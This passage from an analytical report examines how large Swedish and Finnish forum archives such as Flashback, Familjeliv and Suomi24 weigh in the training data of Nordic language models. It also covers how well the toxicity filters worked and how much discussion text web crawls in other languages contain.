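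Some threads may also appear more than once. Öhman and colleagues added Familjeliv after they had searched the rest of the corpus for duplicates, and checked it only against itself. They expected little overlap because they had collected the threads themselves. But some of the same threads could also be in the Common Crawl data, which would make the forum's real share slightly higher than the table shows.

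### AI Sweden's case against filtering hate speech

Sahlgren (2022) explains in a blog post, *The Nordic Pile*, which has the same title as the later paper, that the team left hate speech in the corpus because they wanted a versatile model that others could adapt to many tasks. One such task is detecting and analysing discrimination and hate speech, for research or for moderating a website. A model trained on little of this language would presumably be worse at recognising it.

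Sahlgren acknowledges that the model will be able to reproduce the hostile content and so reinforce the discrimination that already exists online. He accepts that the decision shifts attention to how people use the model, and that anyone who builds on it will need clear guidelines and safety checks. AI Sweden was also setting up a group of researchers from the humanities and social sciences to advise on fairness and unwanted output, and planned to reconsider its filtering decisions as it went along.

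Detection is a reasonable argument for keeping some hate speech in the corpus, but it doesn't justify keeping everything the forums contain and training on it twice, as the team did. A detector can also learn from a small collection of labelled posts, as the one von Essen and Jansson used did. However, filtering by word list can remove posts that quote an insult in order to object to it. Finnish developers who faced a similar choice decided to filter.

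Relying on later safety checks is riskier in a smaller language, where the tools for them may not exist. Ekgren and colleagues found no suitable benchmarks for generative models in the Nordic languages. They evaluated GPT-SW3 by its perplexity on unseen text and its scores on English tests of reasoning and knowledge, neither of which measures how it treats people. Before the open release, AI Sweden gave approved organisations and individuals access for about six months, and Ekgren and colleagues report that no significant flaws or adverse effects emerged. This is mildly reassuring, but they do not describe any systematic measurement of toxicity or stereotypes, and researchers familiar with base models may not complain about rude output.

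The team also wanted the corpus to represent the dialects, social groups and interests of Swedish citizens. They asked the National Library of Sweden, which collects everything published in the country, to cooperate, but the library would not share its data. Sahlgren concedes that the corpus probably represents Swedish internet discourse and the public sector quite well but does not necessarily reflect the whole population. He also doubts that a fully representative collection is possible. For conversation, even the claim about internet discourse seems generous, because about half of the conversational text comes from a site that 1 percent of Swedes read daily. Leaving the text unfiltered does not correct this, because it gives the most weight to the people who write most and the sites that delete least.

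Sahlgren reports that, to protect privacy, the team replaced user names from Flashback and Reddit with random names from official lists. This may also have kept the model from learning that people with certain kinds of names tend to write certain kinds of post. Random names break that link for the writers, but not for people mentioned in their posts.

### Example answers that the base model translated

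GPT-SW3's developers, Ekgren and colleagues, made assistants from four sizes of the base model. They trained them on several open collections of instructions and answers, mostly in English, and on a set they built from FASS, the Swedish guide to medicines. They used the base models to translate one of the open collections, OpenAssistant, from English into Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, and another, Dolly, into Swedish and Danish. The assistants therefore learned to answer in Swedish partly from translations by a model that had trained heavily on Flashback and Familjeliv.

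Translating an answer from English is unlikely to add a forum's opinions to it. Unless the translation goes badly wrong, the English original determines what advice the answer gives, what it claims and whether it declines to help. The forums' habits could have some influence on the model's Swedish wording, such as whether an answer sounds warm or curt, which of several words it uses for a group of people, and whether an English "they" becomes the gender-neutral pronoun *hen* or "he or she".

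Even the wording may come more from other sources than from the forums. The Nordic Pile contains 63.39 gigabytes of sentence pairs from OPUS, a collection of translated texts, which Öhman and colleagues turned into translation exercises. That is almost exactly as much text as the two forums supply together, although it covers several languages. A request to translate an answer looks much more like one of these exercises than like a forum thread, so the model probably translated in the style of OPUS. Researchers could check this by comparing the base model's translations with those of a system not trained on the forums, but Ekgren and colleagues report no such comparison.

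The base model is a more direct route for the forums' influence, since the assistants started from its parameters. Ekgren and colleagues trained them to imitate 331,040 samples, which include every conversation twice in different formats. The developers describe no preference tuning, so the model was never trained to favor a courteous reply over an abusive one. It could have learned to answer ordinary questions politely while still responding like a forum user to prompts that resemble a heated thread. The published comparison of the assistants with their base models uses English benchmarks, on which the average score of the 6.7-billion-parameter version rose from 42.1 to 45.1 percent when the prompts contained no solved examples. The tuning therefore improved some skills, but these benchmarks don't measure the model's manner in Swedish.

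### From forum archives to the open web

Both models are now dated. GPT-SW3 became openly available in November 2023, and Ekgren and colleagues acknowledged that the leading models from large companies could already handle the Nordic languages reasonably well, often better than a native model. AI Sweden changed its approach to training data within a year. *SWEb* (Norlund, Isbister and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 1.01 trillion tokens in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, about half of it Swedish. The corpus comes entirely from Common Crawl and contains no separate forum archives.

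The change probably reduced the forums' share greatly. Judging from GPT-SW3's training mixture, the two forums contain about 15 billion tokens. If SWEb included all of that text once, the forums would make up about 3 percent of its Swedish part, compared with 20 percent in the Nordic Pile. The true figure could be lower, because Common Crawl skips sites that opt out of crawling. It could also be higher, because SWEb combines 98 snapshots of the web from 2013 to 2024, and Norlund and colleagues removed duplicates only within each snapshot. A forum thread that stays online for years can therefore appear many more times than a news page that is soon taken down. SWEb includes each document's web address, so anyone can count how much of the corpus comes from either forum.

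SWEb may also contain more varied conversation than the Nordic Pile. Norlund and colleagues marked up 1,380 pages by hand and trained a model on them to separate a page's main text from menus and advertisements. They told the annotators to keep readers' comments on blogs and articles, so the dataset includes writing by people who comment on newspaper stories or friends' blogs and may never have visited Flashback. These people may not be more polite, since comment sections also have a reputation for rudeness.

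AI Sweden still leaves the filtering of hate speech to whoever trains the model. SWEb's four quality filters remove documents that are very short, repetitive, or made up mostly of symbols or headings, and none of them depends on what a text says. SWEb also drops the Nordic Pile's list of flagged words. Norlund and colleagues warn that the corpus may contain offensive or threatening text and recommend that developers filter it further if their use requires it.

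To test the corpus, the researchers trained a model with 1.82 billion parameters on part of it and another on the same web pages processed with FineWeb, a leading method for cleaning web text. The two did about equally well on 460 sentence-completion questions from the Swedish university admissions test. In one, the model chooses a word for an outfit of blazer, pleated trousers and white sneakers. The questions test vocabulary and reading, so the result cannot show whether replacing forum archives with the open web changed how a model addresses people or what it says about them.

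## Finnish: Suomi24 and the effect of filtering

Finnish developers have also trained models on the archive of a national forum, Suomi24 ("Finland24"), but unlike AI Sweden they first removed text that a classifier marked as toxic. Suomi24 is the largest online discussion site in Finland. *Multilingual is not enough* (2019), the paper behind an earlier Finnish language model, describes it as covering a broad range of topics and levels of formality. Researchers can get the archive from the Language Bank of Finland, whose copy for 2001 to 2020 has 95 million comments and 5 billion words. That is more than twenty times as much text as the Danish corpora have from the horse forum.

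*FinGPT* (Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues, 2023) describes seven models with 186 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained only on Finnish. They are a useful case because they had to learn how people converse from Finnish text, apart from some machine-translated web pages, while GPT-SW3 and most of the Danish models could also learn it from English.

### The forum's share of FinGPT

After cleaning, Suomi24 supplied 20.6 billion of the 207 billion characters in the FinGPT corpus, or 9.9 percent. That is only about four characters for every word in the original archive, so the cleaning probably removed much of it. Most of the removed text was presumably duplicate, since the quality and toxicity filters each took out only a few percent.

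The forum's mixture weight was slightly lower, at 8.9 percent. Luukkonen and colleagues gave extra passes to Wikipedia, old books, news and one of the web crawls, but not to Suomi24. The FinGPT models were still trained on each comment about eight times, because the developers repeated the whole mixture.

The only other forum the developers list separately is r/Suomi, the largest Finnish section of Reddit, with a mixture weight of 0.3 percent. Suomi24 therefore supplies about 97 percent of the separately listed forum text. The concentration is 0.94, higher than in the Danish Gigaword Corpus (0.78) or the Swedish part of the Nordic Pile (0.47).

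### Discussion hidden in the web crawls

These figures leave out forum threads and comments in the general web text. The amount of such text is unknown for the Danish and Swedish corpora but can be estimated for Finnish, because Luukkonen and colleagues used a classifier to sort the pages in their three web crawls by register. A register is a kind of text defined by its purpose and situation, such as narrative, instructions or discussion.

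The oldest crawl, Parsebank, was 15 percent discussion. The other two, mC4 and CC-Fi, were 7 percent each. Multiplying these shares by the crawls' mixture weights gives

0.15 × 22.7 + 0.07 × 20.0 + 0.07 × 34.4 ≈ 7.2

percentage points of discussion on top of the two forum archives.

| Source | Mixture weight | Share that is discussion | Discussion as a share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suomi24 | 8.9% | 100% | 8.9% |
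| Finnish Reddit | 0.3% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Parsebank | 22.7% | 15% | 3.4% |
| mC4 | 20.0% | 7% | 1.4% |
| CC-Fi | 34.4% | 7% | 2.4% |
| Total | | | 16.4% |

By this estimate, discussion makes up about a sixth of the training mixture, and the Suomi24 archive supplies 54 percent of that discussion rather than 97 percent. If the discussion in the crawls came from many small sites, the concentration would fall to about 0.3, the same as for a little over three equally sized sources.

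But some of the discussion in the crawls may also come from Suomi24. The developers removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a thread could appear in the forum archive and again in each crawl. Parsebank is the most likely to contain such threads, because its makers started partly from a registry of Finnish web domains, and Suomi24 has a Finnish domain. The crawls overlap with one another, since 65 percent of the web addresses in mC4 also occur in CC-Fi. If all the discussion in the crawls came from Suomi24, the forum would supply 98 percent of the total. The true figure is therefore between 54 and 98 percent, if the register shares are right. Researchers could narrow this range by counting the forum's pages in mC4 and CC-Fi, which both record web addresses.

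The register shares are also uncertain. They may count documents rather than characters, in which case the estimate is too low if discussion pages are longer than average and too high if they are shorter. The classifier left 9 to 14 percent of the pages unlabeled, and some of those may be discussion. Luukkonen and colleagues didn't classify a smaller collection of web pages from the National Library of Finland, which may include readers' comments.

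### A filter trained on translated English

The toxicity filter is itself a language model. In *Toxicity Detection in Finnish Using Machine Translation*, Eskelinen, Silvala and colleagues (2023) trained FinBERT, a model for analysing Finnish text, to recognise general toxicity and five narrower kinds, such as insults and threats. No public Finnish examples existed, so they took 223,549 comments from an English dataset that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had built from discussions among Wikipedia editors. They translated the comments with the service DeepL for less than 100 dollars and kept the English labels. FinBERT's original training data included Suomi24 posts, so the classifier was based on at least some informal Finnish.

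For FinGPT, Luukkonen and colleagues ran this classifier over everything except news, Wikipedia and old books. It removed between 1 and 5 percent of most sources, including Suomi24, but 23 percent of CC-Fi. They suggest CC-Fi lost more because it was the only crawl not already filtered for obscenity.

If these percentages refer to characters, the filter deleted about 24 billion characters from CC-Fi and at most about 1.1 billion from Suomi24. Any effect of the filter on the models therefore comes mostly from removing web text in CC-Fi. Suomi24 also appears to be much less toxic than unfiltered web pages, at least as this classifier measures toxicity. The forum's reputation may be worse than its average post, or moderators may have deleted the worst posts before anyone archived them. Either way, the figures are consistent with the Danish compilers' warning about uncurated web text.

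### How well the English labels fit Finnish

To test the classifier on real Finnish, Eskelinen and colleagues built a test set from Suomi24. They scored 945,867 comments with an early version of the classifier, which rated most of them very unlikely to be toxic. They drew equal numbers of comments from each level of predicted toxicity so the sample would include many doubtful cases. Three native speakers judged each comment for one of the six labels, following Jigsaw's English definitions with some additions of their own. The final set has 2,260 comments on which all three agreed, immediately or after discussion.

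In the table, precision is the share of comments flagged by the classifier that people had also given the label, and recall is the share of comments with the label that the classifier found. The last column shows how often all three annotators agreed after discussing an initial batch and writing guidelines.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Unanimous agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in general | 0.60 | 0.79 | 54% |
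| Obscenity | 0.64 | 0.82 | 62% |
| Insult | 0.59 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Identity attack | 0.73 | 0.32 | 67% |
| Threat | 0.32 | 0.29 | 80% |
| Severe toxicity | 0.12 | 0.29 | 66% |

After Eskelinen and colleagues corrected for the surplus of doubtful cases in the forum sample, the classifier did about as well on the forum as on translated Wikipedia comments. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.67 on the forum, up from 0.58 before the correction, and 0.66 on the translated comments. Translation doesn't seem to be the main weakness. When they translated the comments back into English and trained an English classifier on them, it scored 0.67, slightly below the 0.69 of one trained on the originals.

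The differences between the labels matter more for a model's values. The classifier found 82 percent of the obscene comments but only 32 percent of the attacks on people for their identity, such as religion or sexuality. The annotators agreed about identity attacks slightly more often than about obscenity, so the lower figure is not simply the result of a vague category. A filter like this is likely to remove swearing far more reliably than prejudice. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the classifier can still give the general toxicity label to an identity attack it misses.

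The filter can also remove harmless comments. The classifier marked a Finnish comment meaning "Are you possibly gay?" as toxic, although the annotators did not consider it an identity attack. Eskelinen and colleagues think the classifier had come to associate the word "gay" with toxicity. If such mistakes are common, filtering removes ordinary conversations about gay people along with the hostile ones, and the language model learns less about how people discuss the subject politely.

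Some of the trouble does come from translation. DeepL turned "You little son of a bitch" into *Senkin pikku paskiainen*, which is milder and can be affectionate, but the translated comment kept the English original's label of severe toxicity. Eskelinen observes in a later thesis, *Machine Translation and Toxicity Detection in Finnish* (2025), that the translations are in written Finnish, not the colloquial language of social media.

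For the thesis, Eskelinen went through 600 of the Suomi24 comments again and marked each one as toxic or not. She marked as toxic 41 of the 45 comments that the first study had labelled toxic in general, but only 19 of the 42 that it had labelled obscene. She concluded that the original labels were too sensitive to swearwords, which people can also use in a friendly way. The result suggests that a filter that discards every obscene text removes a lot of harmless Finnish. It doesn't prove that Finns and Americans see swearing differently, because the judgements are one person's and Jigsaw's own scheme treats obscenity and toxicity as separate labels.

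Luukkonen and colleagues were more cautious with another translated dataset, a test of popular misconceptions. They removed about 40 percent of its questions as too specific to the United States. The Jigsaw comments were not checked this way before being used to train the filter.

### What the models produced

Luukkonen and colleagues measured toxicity by having each FinGPT model generate text without a prompt and running the output through the classifier. The classifier labelled between 1.7 and 2.4 percent of the texts toxic. The figures were 5.2 and 5.4 percent for two earlier Finnish models, whose developer had not filtered the training text for toxicity. Among the FinGPT models, the rate rose steadily with size, perhaps because larger models reproduce the rarer kinds of text in their corpus more faithfully.

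The drop varied by category. The largest FinGPT model produced insults about a quarter as often as the larger of the earlier models (0.31 against 1.34 percent) and identity attacks about a third as often (0.07 against 0.19 percent). Threats were equally rare in both.

This is the clearest sign in the Nordic cases that filtering changes what a model writes, but it is weaker than it looks because the same classifier filtered the training text and scored the output. Any hostility the classifier misses would stay in the training text and go uncounted in the output. The researchers checked a small sample of the output by hand, which guards against gross errors but not this one.

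The comparison also can't separate the filter's effect from that of other changes. The earlier models came from a 2022 master's thesis, and their developer trained them on a different corpus. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hatanp describes one of them as an old GPT-2 type model that better Finnish models have overtaken, but doesn't list its training data, so it is unclear whether the data included Suomi24. The six datasets listed for another early model, *GPT-2 large for Finnish*, do include the forum, but that model seems to be among those that Luukkonen and colleagues left out of the toxicity test for technical reasons.

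An average over unprompted texts could also hide a much higher rate of toxicity in conversation. If a sixth of the largest model's texts resembled forum discussion, in line with the training mixture, and all the toxic texts were among them, about one in seven of those discussions would be toxic. This is an upper limit, and the actual rate is probably lower. A test with prompts that resemble forum threads would have measured it.

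Two other tests are even less informative about the forum. In one, the models chose between pairs of answers in a translated English test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. All of them scored near or below chance in these three categories. This is unsurprising because the models had no training as assistants, and low scores may reflect poor understanding as much as poor values. One item, for example, is an anagram of the Finnish word for oat porridge.

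The other test measured gender stereotypes about occupations. Finnish has no separate words for "he" and "she", so Luukkonen and colleagues gave the 13-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The name of the electrician was" and counted the male and female names that followed. They compared the results with official employment figures and concluded that the model broadly reflects the labour market. It does in many occupations, but it tends to exaggerate gender imbalances. It produced only male names for electricians, 3 percent of whom are women, and only female names for practical nurses, 11 percent of whom are men.

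In other occupations the model was far off, mostly by naming too many men:

| Occupation | Men in Finland | Male names from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bank worker | 22% | 84% |
| Office cleaner | 17% | 68% |
| Senior physician | 40% | 91% |
| Seller | 35% | 78% |
| Study adviser | 29% | 1% |

The largest gap, for secretaries (13 percent against 78), may be due to the wording of the prompt. The Finnish term it used, *yleissihteeri*, is an official category of office worker, but in everyday use it usually means the secretary-general of an organisation. The other gaps are harder to explain away, and they show that the model didn't simply absorb the facts of the labour market. They don't show whether it got its picture of these occupations from Suomi24. "The name of the physician was" sounds more like a news story or a novel than a forum post, so the model probably relied mainly on what it had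 learned from narrative text, the most common register in all three crawls.

None of these tests isolates the effect of Suomi24, because every FinGPT model was trained on the same mixture. Since the filter also changed the forum's text, researchers would need to compare models trained without the forum, with the filtered forum, and with the unfiltered forum. They would also need a second classifier or human judges to score the output.

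### Suomi24 in Poro and its successors

FinGPT is now mainly of historical interest. *Pretraining Large Language Models for Finnish* (Luukkonen, 2025), a thesis by the FinGPT paper's lead author, calls FinGPT's models, datasets and evaluations somewhat outdated. However, the next large Finnish model reused most of the data.

That model was Poro 34B, trained on Finnish, English and programming code. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues, 2024) reports that Suomi24 and Reddit make up about 13 percent of its Finnish text, up from 10 percent in FinGPT. The main reason is copyright, as with the Danish forum. The National Library of Finland had lent the FinGPT team electronic books and archived web pages that nobody could redistribute. The Poro team left them out because it wanted to release its data openly. Leaving them out would by itself raise the two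 forums' share to about 11 percent of the characters. The rest of the increase may come from counting tokens instead of characters, since informal spellings tend to split into more tokens.

The two forums make up a much smaller share of Poro's full training mixture than of its Finnish data. Only about 13 percent of the trillion training tokens are Finnish, so the forums supply about 1.7 percent of the total, or 17 billion tokens. Slightly over half of the tokens are English, so Poro, unlike FinGPT, could learn a good part of its conversational behaviour from English.

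The Poro paper doesn't show whether it did. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the grammar, coherence and vocabulary of Finnish texts that Poro and other models wrote from news headlines and thesis titles. Poro did about as well as FinGPT, but such prompts are unlikely to produce conversation, and GPT-4 did not score manners or opinions. The researchers also lacked the resources for ablation studies, which involve retraining a model with one component removed. They warn that the output may reflect problems in the training text.

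One of their findings bears on tests of values. Llama 33B, trained mostly on English, scored higher than FinGPT on largely translated multiple-choice questions. Yet GPT-4 preferred Llama's Finnish news text to Poro's only 2 percent of the time. A model can evidently do well on translated questions without being able to write decent Finnish, so translated tests of honesty or harmlessness may also be a poor guide to how a model treats Finnish users.

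Researchers used translated English examples to turn Poro into an assistant, much as AI Sweden had done. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) reports that Poro itself did the translation. A collection of English conversations yielded 4,399 usable Finnish samples, and a second dataset yielded 6,037 pairs for preference tuning. As with GPT-SW3, the forum could have influenced the wording of these examples but could hardly have influenced their content.

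The current generation starts from a foreign model. According to AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* (2026), the developers made the Poro 2 models, released in 2025, by continuing the pretraining of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The 2026 release builds on the smaller model, can handle much longer texts, and includes a version that solves mathematical problems in Finnish and English.

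Suomi24 is harder to trace in these models. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how openly developers document their models, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper for Poro 2, only a blog post. *Poro 2 70B Base Model Overview*, a page from a company that hosts the model, puts the extra training at 165 billion tokens, 30 percent of them Finnish. If the forums made up the same 13 percent of the Finnish text as in Poro, they would supply about 6.4 billion tokens, or about 4 percent of this stage. Llama had already learned to converse from other text by then. Judging by the Danish experiment with Gemma, Suomi24 therefore probably has less influence on Poro 2 than on FinGPT, even if the whole archive is still in the training data.

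## How common forum dominance is in other languages

Danish, Swedish and Finnish developers could use forum archives that somebody had already collected. For most other languages, developers rely on general web crawls, which mix forum threads with pages from shops, newspapers and blogs. The broadest evidence on how much discussion these crawls contain comes from HPLT (High-Performance Language Technologies), a European academic project. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies* (Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the project's corpus, which has about 7.6 trillion words in 193 languages. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which has 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Both versions draw on Common Crawl and the Internet Archive and label pages by register in about 100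 languages.

### How the register labels are made

The labels come from a classifier described in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024). It was trained and tested on 72,504 web pages in 16 languages. People had sorted these pages by hand into nine main registers and 16 narrower ones. The main register "interactive discussion" matches "forum" in a simpler scheme. Blogs count as narrative or opinion and reviews as opinion, so the discussion share leaves out much informal writing.

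The classifier reads the first 512 tokens of a page and gives each register a score between 0 and 1. It labels the page with every register whose score passes a threshold, so a page can have several labels or none. One Swedish page in the training data opens with the writer's breakfast before a morning of berry picking and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs, so it counts as both a narrative blog and a recipe.

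In the five languages with large training sets (English, Finnish, French, Swedish and Turkish), the classifier reached an average F1 score of 77 percent. In 11 languages not used in training, the scores ranged from 51 to 82 percent. Even two human annotators labelling the same pages agreed on only 78 percent in French, 80 percent in Finnish and 84 percent in Swedish. Henriksson and colleagues think that many web pages are ambiguous, because the score rose above 90 percent once they removed pages with uncertain labels. But they identified those pages by looking for strong disagreement between the classifier and the human label, so some of the improvement was guaranteed.

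Such errors distort the figures for a rare register more than those for a common one. If discussion makes up a share *p* of the pages, the classifier will report a share of

m = r × p + f × (1 − p)

where *r* is the proportion of discussion pages it finds and *f* is the proportion of other pages it mistakes for discussion. Suppose it finds 80 percent of the discussion and mislabels 2 percent of everything else. A language with 1 percent discussion would then appear to have 2.8 percent, while one with 20 percent would appear to have 17.6. The classifier would make languages look more alike than they are.

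Some conversation is removed before classification. Burchell and colleagues set their extraction software to leave out comments, so the second version of HPLT excludes readers' replies under news stories. They also discarded documents that had fewer than 500 characters or averaged fewer than five words per line, which probably removed some threads made up of short replies. AI Sweden, by contrast, chose to include comments in SWEb.

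The label percentages are also shares of pages, not of words. The average Swedish document in the second version has about 3,800 characters, and the average Flashback thread in the Nordic Pile was about three times as long. If discussion made up 6.5 percent of Swedish pages and those pages were as long as Flashback threads, it would make up nearly a fifth of the text. The real difference in length is probably smaller, because forums split long threads over several pages and a crawler stores each page separately.

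### How much discussion the web contains

In the second version of HPLT, 6.5 percent of English pages have discussion as their only label. Informational description (27.1 percent) and narrative (18.1 percent) are far more common. Another 23.6 percent have more than one label, and an unknown number of these contain discussion.

*Towards better structured and less noisy Web data* (Laippala, Salmela and colleagues, 2022) provides hand-labelled samples of random Common Crawl pages in several other languages. The table combines six of these samples with the classifier's results for English and Yiddish and with the figures for the three crawls behind the Finnish model FinGPT.

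| Language | Pages that are discussion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yiddish | 20% | Classifier, HPLT 3.0 |
| Finnish | 7–15% | Classifier, three web crawls |
| English | 6.5% | Classifier, second version of HPLT |
| Portuguese | 1.8% | Annotators, 334 pages |
| Catalan | 1.8% | Annotators, 111 pages |
| Chinese | 1.6% | Annotators, 317 pages |
| Hindi | 0.6% | Annotators, 161 pages |
| Urdu | 0.6% | Annotators, 160 pages |
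| Indonesian | 0.4% | Annotators, 1,190 pages |

The low hand-labelled shares don't prove that people discuss less in these languages. Laippala and colleagues counted pages that mix registers separately, and these made up 504 of the 1,190 Indonesian pages. If many of them combine, say, an article with a discussion, the true share could be many times higher. The other samples are small, and one discussion page in 160 is compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to more than 3 percent. The crawls also differ, since HPLT includes Internet Archive pages from as early as 2012, when forums may have been busier.

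Oepen and colleagues list Yiddish as an outlier because discussion is unusually prominent there, whereas in most languages the most common register is narrative, especially news reports. The 20 percent figure for discussion in Yiddish needs some caution, since Yiddish is not among the 16 languages in which Henriksson and colleagues had texts labelled by hand, and Oepen and colleagues used a retrained version of the classifier. But the classifier would have to be badly wrong about Yiddish in particular to give 20 percent if the true share were ordinary.

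For most languages, Oepen and colleagues describe the largest registers without saying how much of the text is discussion. Narrative makes up 84 percent of the pages in Nepali, 77 percent in Somali and Bengali, and 73 percent in Kannada, so discussion can hardly be common there. These figures may be too high. Laippala and colleagues labelled an earlier corpus automatically and classed the vast majority of its Hindi and Urdu pages as narrative, but their annotators labelled only 51 percent of the Hindi sample and 59 percent of the Urdu sample as narrative alone. The two sets of pages came from different crawls, which may explain some of the gap.

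In HPLT's Danish data, 33 percent of the pages are informational persuasion, a register made up largely of product descriptions, and 24 percent are narrative. The proportions are similar in Czech, Polish, Slovak, French, Dutch and German. Training on HPLT would therefore expose a Danish model to a lot of sales copy, while training on the Danish Gigaword Corpus would expose it mostly to laws, parliamentary records and the horse forum.

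### One forum or a thousand

A register share does not show how many sites the discussion comes from. A model would learn one community's habits if a single forum supplied the whole 6.5 percent, but something closer to an average if a thousand forums supplied equal parts.

Counting the web addresses in each language's corpus would show how common forum dominance is. Burchell and colleagues examined which sites occur most often in each language, but they grouped them into blogging platforms, Wikipedia, news and religious sites, with no category for forums. They found that the larger languages drew on a wide variety of sites, with no clear majority source. One forum is therefore unlikely to dominate the entire web corpus of such a language, but it could still supply most of the discussion in it.

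Such counts also depend on how thoroughly the compilers removed duplicates. Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents for more than 20 languages in the second version of HPLT, but for only seven in the third. Its share of the Occitan pages fell from 62 to 25 percent. The main reason is that Burchell and colleagues removed duplicates only within each crawl for the second version, so a page that stayed online for years could enter the corpus many times. For the third, Oepen and colleagues removed duplicates across crawls in every language except English, Russian and Chinese. Repeated copies may also inflate the forums' share of SWEb.

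The size of a language's web gives a rough idea of how large a forum must be to dominate discussion in that language. The next table is based on word counts from the second version of HPLT and on the assumption that discussion makes up 6.5 percent of the words in each language, the same as its share of pages in English. The last column gives half of the estimated number of discussion words.

| Language | Words in HPLT | Discussion at 6.5% | Forum text needed to supply half |
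|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 88.6 billion | 5.8 billion | 2.9 billion |
| Danish | 21.2 billion | 1.4 billion | 690 million |
| Bulgarian | 15.3 billion | 990 million | 500 million |
| Icelandic | 1.5 billion | 100 million | 50 million |
| Swahili | 718 million | 47 million | 23 million |
| Pashto | 279 million | 18 million | 9 million |

The assumption is crude. If discussion makes up twice the assumed share of a language's text, a forum has to be twice as large to supply the same fraction of it. But languages differ so much that the general pattern would hold even if the assumption were quite wrong. A Swahili forum a tenth the size of the Danish horse forum could supply half of the Swahili discussion, while a Persian forum would have to be more than ten times as large as the horse forum to do the same in Persian.

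By this measure, the horse forum would not dominate Danish discussion on the open web. Even if the crawlers had collected every thread, its 228.9 million words would make up about 1 percent of HPLT's Danish text and about a sixth of the estimated discussion. A developer willing to train on crawled pages could avoid the forum's near-monopoly in the openly licensed corpora.

The Swedish and Finnish forums are different because they are so large. The Suomi24 text in FinGPT has 20.6 billion characters, equal in size to 13 percent of the Finnish text in the second version of HPLT. The text from Flashback and Familjeliv is equal to about a quarter of the Swedish text. Both figures are well above the 6.5 percent assumed in the table for all discussion. HPLT presumably contains only part of these archives, or else discussion is far more common in Swedish and Finnish than in English. Either way, the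 forums are big enough to supply most of the discussion in an ordinary crawl, if crawlers reach enough of their pages.

Several languages outside the Nordic countries have well-known national forums that could be similarly dominant, including Pantip in Thai, Voz in Vietnamese, Ninisite in Persian, BG-Mamma in Bulgarian and JamiiForums in Swahili. These are only candidates, because a forum's fame doesn't show how much of its text a crawler collected or how much survived the filters. Researchers could test them by counting the words from each site in the pages HPLT labels as discussion, then calculating how concentrated those words are in a few sites.

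Yiddish looks like the most promising language to check first. The second version of HPLT has only 128,300 Yiddish documents, with 77.5 million words, about a third as many as the horse forum alone. If a fifth of those words were discussion, as the share of discussion pages in the third version suggests, that would be about 15 million words, few enough that they could all have come from one busy forum.

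### Where scripture, Wikipedia and news fill the corpus

In many of the smallest languages, the web contains little except edited text, so a dominant forum is not the problem. Oepen and colleagues found that biblical websites supplied more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African. The following table shows which kind of source or register stands out in several languages. The figures for Crimean Tatar and Malay come from the second version of HPLT, and the rest come from the third.

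| Language | Prominent source or register | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Bemba | Biblical sites | 100% (rounded) |
| Sango | Biblical sites | 93% |
| Dyula | Biblical sites | 90% |
| Santali | Wikipedia | 85% |
| Nepali | Narrative, mostly news | 84% |
| Crimean Tatar | News sites | 61% |
| Malay | Blogging platforms | 50% |
| Esperanto | Encyclopaedia articles | 50% |

Concentration in these corpora can be as high as in the Danish case. Wikipedia alone gives the full set of Santali documents a concentration of at least 0.85², or 0.72, which is close to the 0.78 for Danish, though the Danish figure covers only social media text. A model trained mostly on Wikipedia articles has few examples of one person answering another, so it may have to learn how to converse from English or another large language and apply that in Santali.

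Religious text may affect a model's values more directly than an encyclopaedia would, because it contains explicit moral instruction. Burchell and colleagues warn that the excess of religious material in smaller languages could bias models towards that domain. Some of the material seems to come from one denomination, since "Jehovah's Witnesses" is among the most frequent phrases in Tswana and Pedi, and "Jehovah" is frequent in Ewe, Tumbuka, Bemba and Kamba. If a Bemba model gave strict answers about marriage or obedience, the likely source would be scripture and religious organisations' literature. This is a prediction from the corpus, and Burchell and colleagues did not test any model for it.

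News text can also come from only a few sites. Burchell and colleagues report that some languages get a significant part of their text from the regional sites of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, two American international broadcasters. PashtoCorp, a 2026 Pashto corpus, is 87.8 percent news and web crawl. A separate forum archive could therefore make up only a small part of it, but the crawled text may itself contain discussion, as the crawls behind FinGPT did.

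Language identification is also difficult for small languages with a larger relative. The Bosnian part of HPLT 3.0 consists mostly of Serbian, and the Asturian part often contains Spanish. A count of forums in such a corpus could therefore reflect the larger language's web instead.

### Which languages the worry fits

For a few forums to dominate, a language needs an active public web old enough to have produced a large archive, and few other sources of informal writing. The largest languages meet the first condition but usually not the second, because their discussion is spread over many sites. Bemba and Santali do not meet the first condition. The languages that meet both have a few million to perhaps a hundred million speakers and a long-established forum. They include Swedish, Finnish and possibly Bulgarian, Thai and Persian.

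Even among these, the number of speakers is a poor guide, because people in different countries write in different places. In the second version of HPLT, blogging platforms supplied half of the Malay documents, 24 percent of the Greek, 16 percent of the Finnish and 13 percent of the Swedish. One company runs each platform, but each blog has its own author, so blog text should vary more in opinion than text from a single forum with common rules. Blogs give fewer examples of replies, since a post is mostly one person talking and HPLT's removal of comments takes out many of the responses. A Malay model might therefore learn varied opinions from blogs and still depend on a few forums for how people argue or give advice.

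Forum dominance depends at least as much on the choice of corpus as on the language. Developers who use only openly licensed text may end up with one forum in a language whose web has hundreds, as in Denmark. Developers who add a forum's complete archive to a web crawl, as in Sweden and Finland, raise that forum's share above what it would be in the crawl alone.

Oepen and colleagues also trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on HPLT 3.0 and three other web corpora, in nine languages, and compared them on 127 tasks. The tasks include recognising toxic text and giving truthful answers, but none measures how often the models themselves insult people or repeat stereotypes. Researchers could use the register labels in HPLT 3.0 to compare models trained with and without discussion pages in any of 104 languages.

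## Training the same model on different sources: Indonesian corpora and text registers

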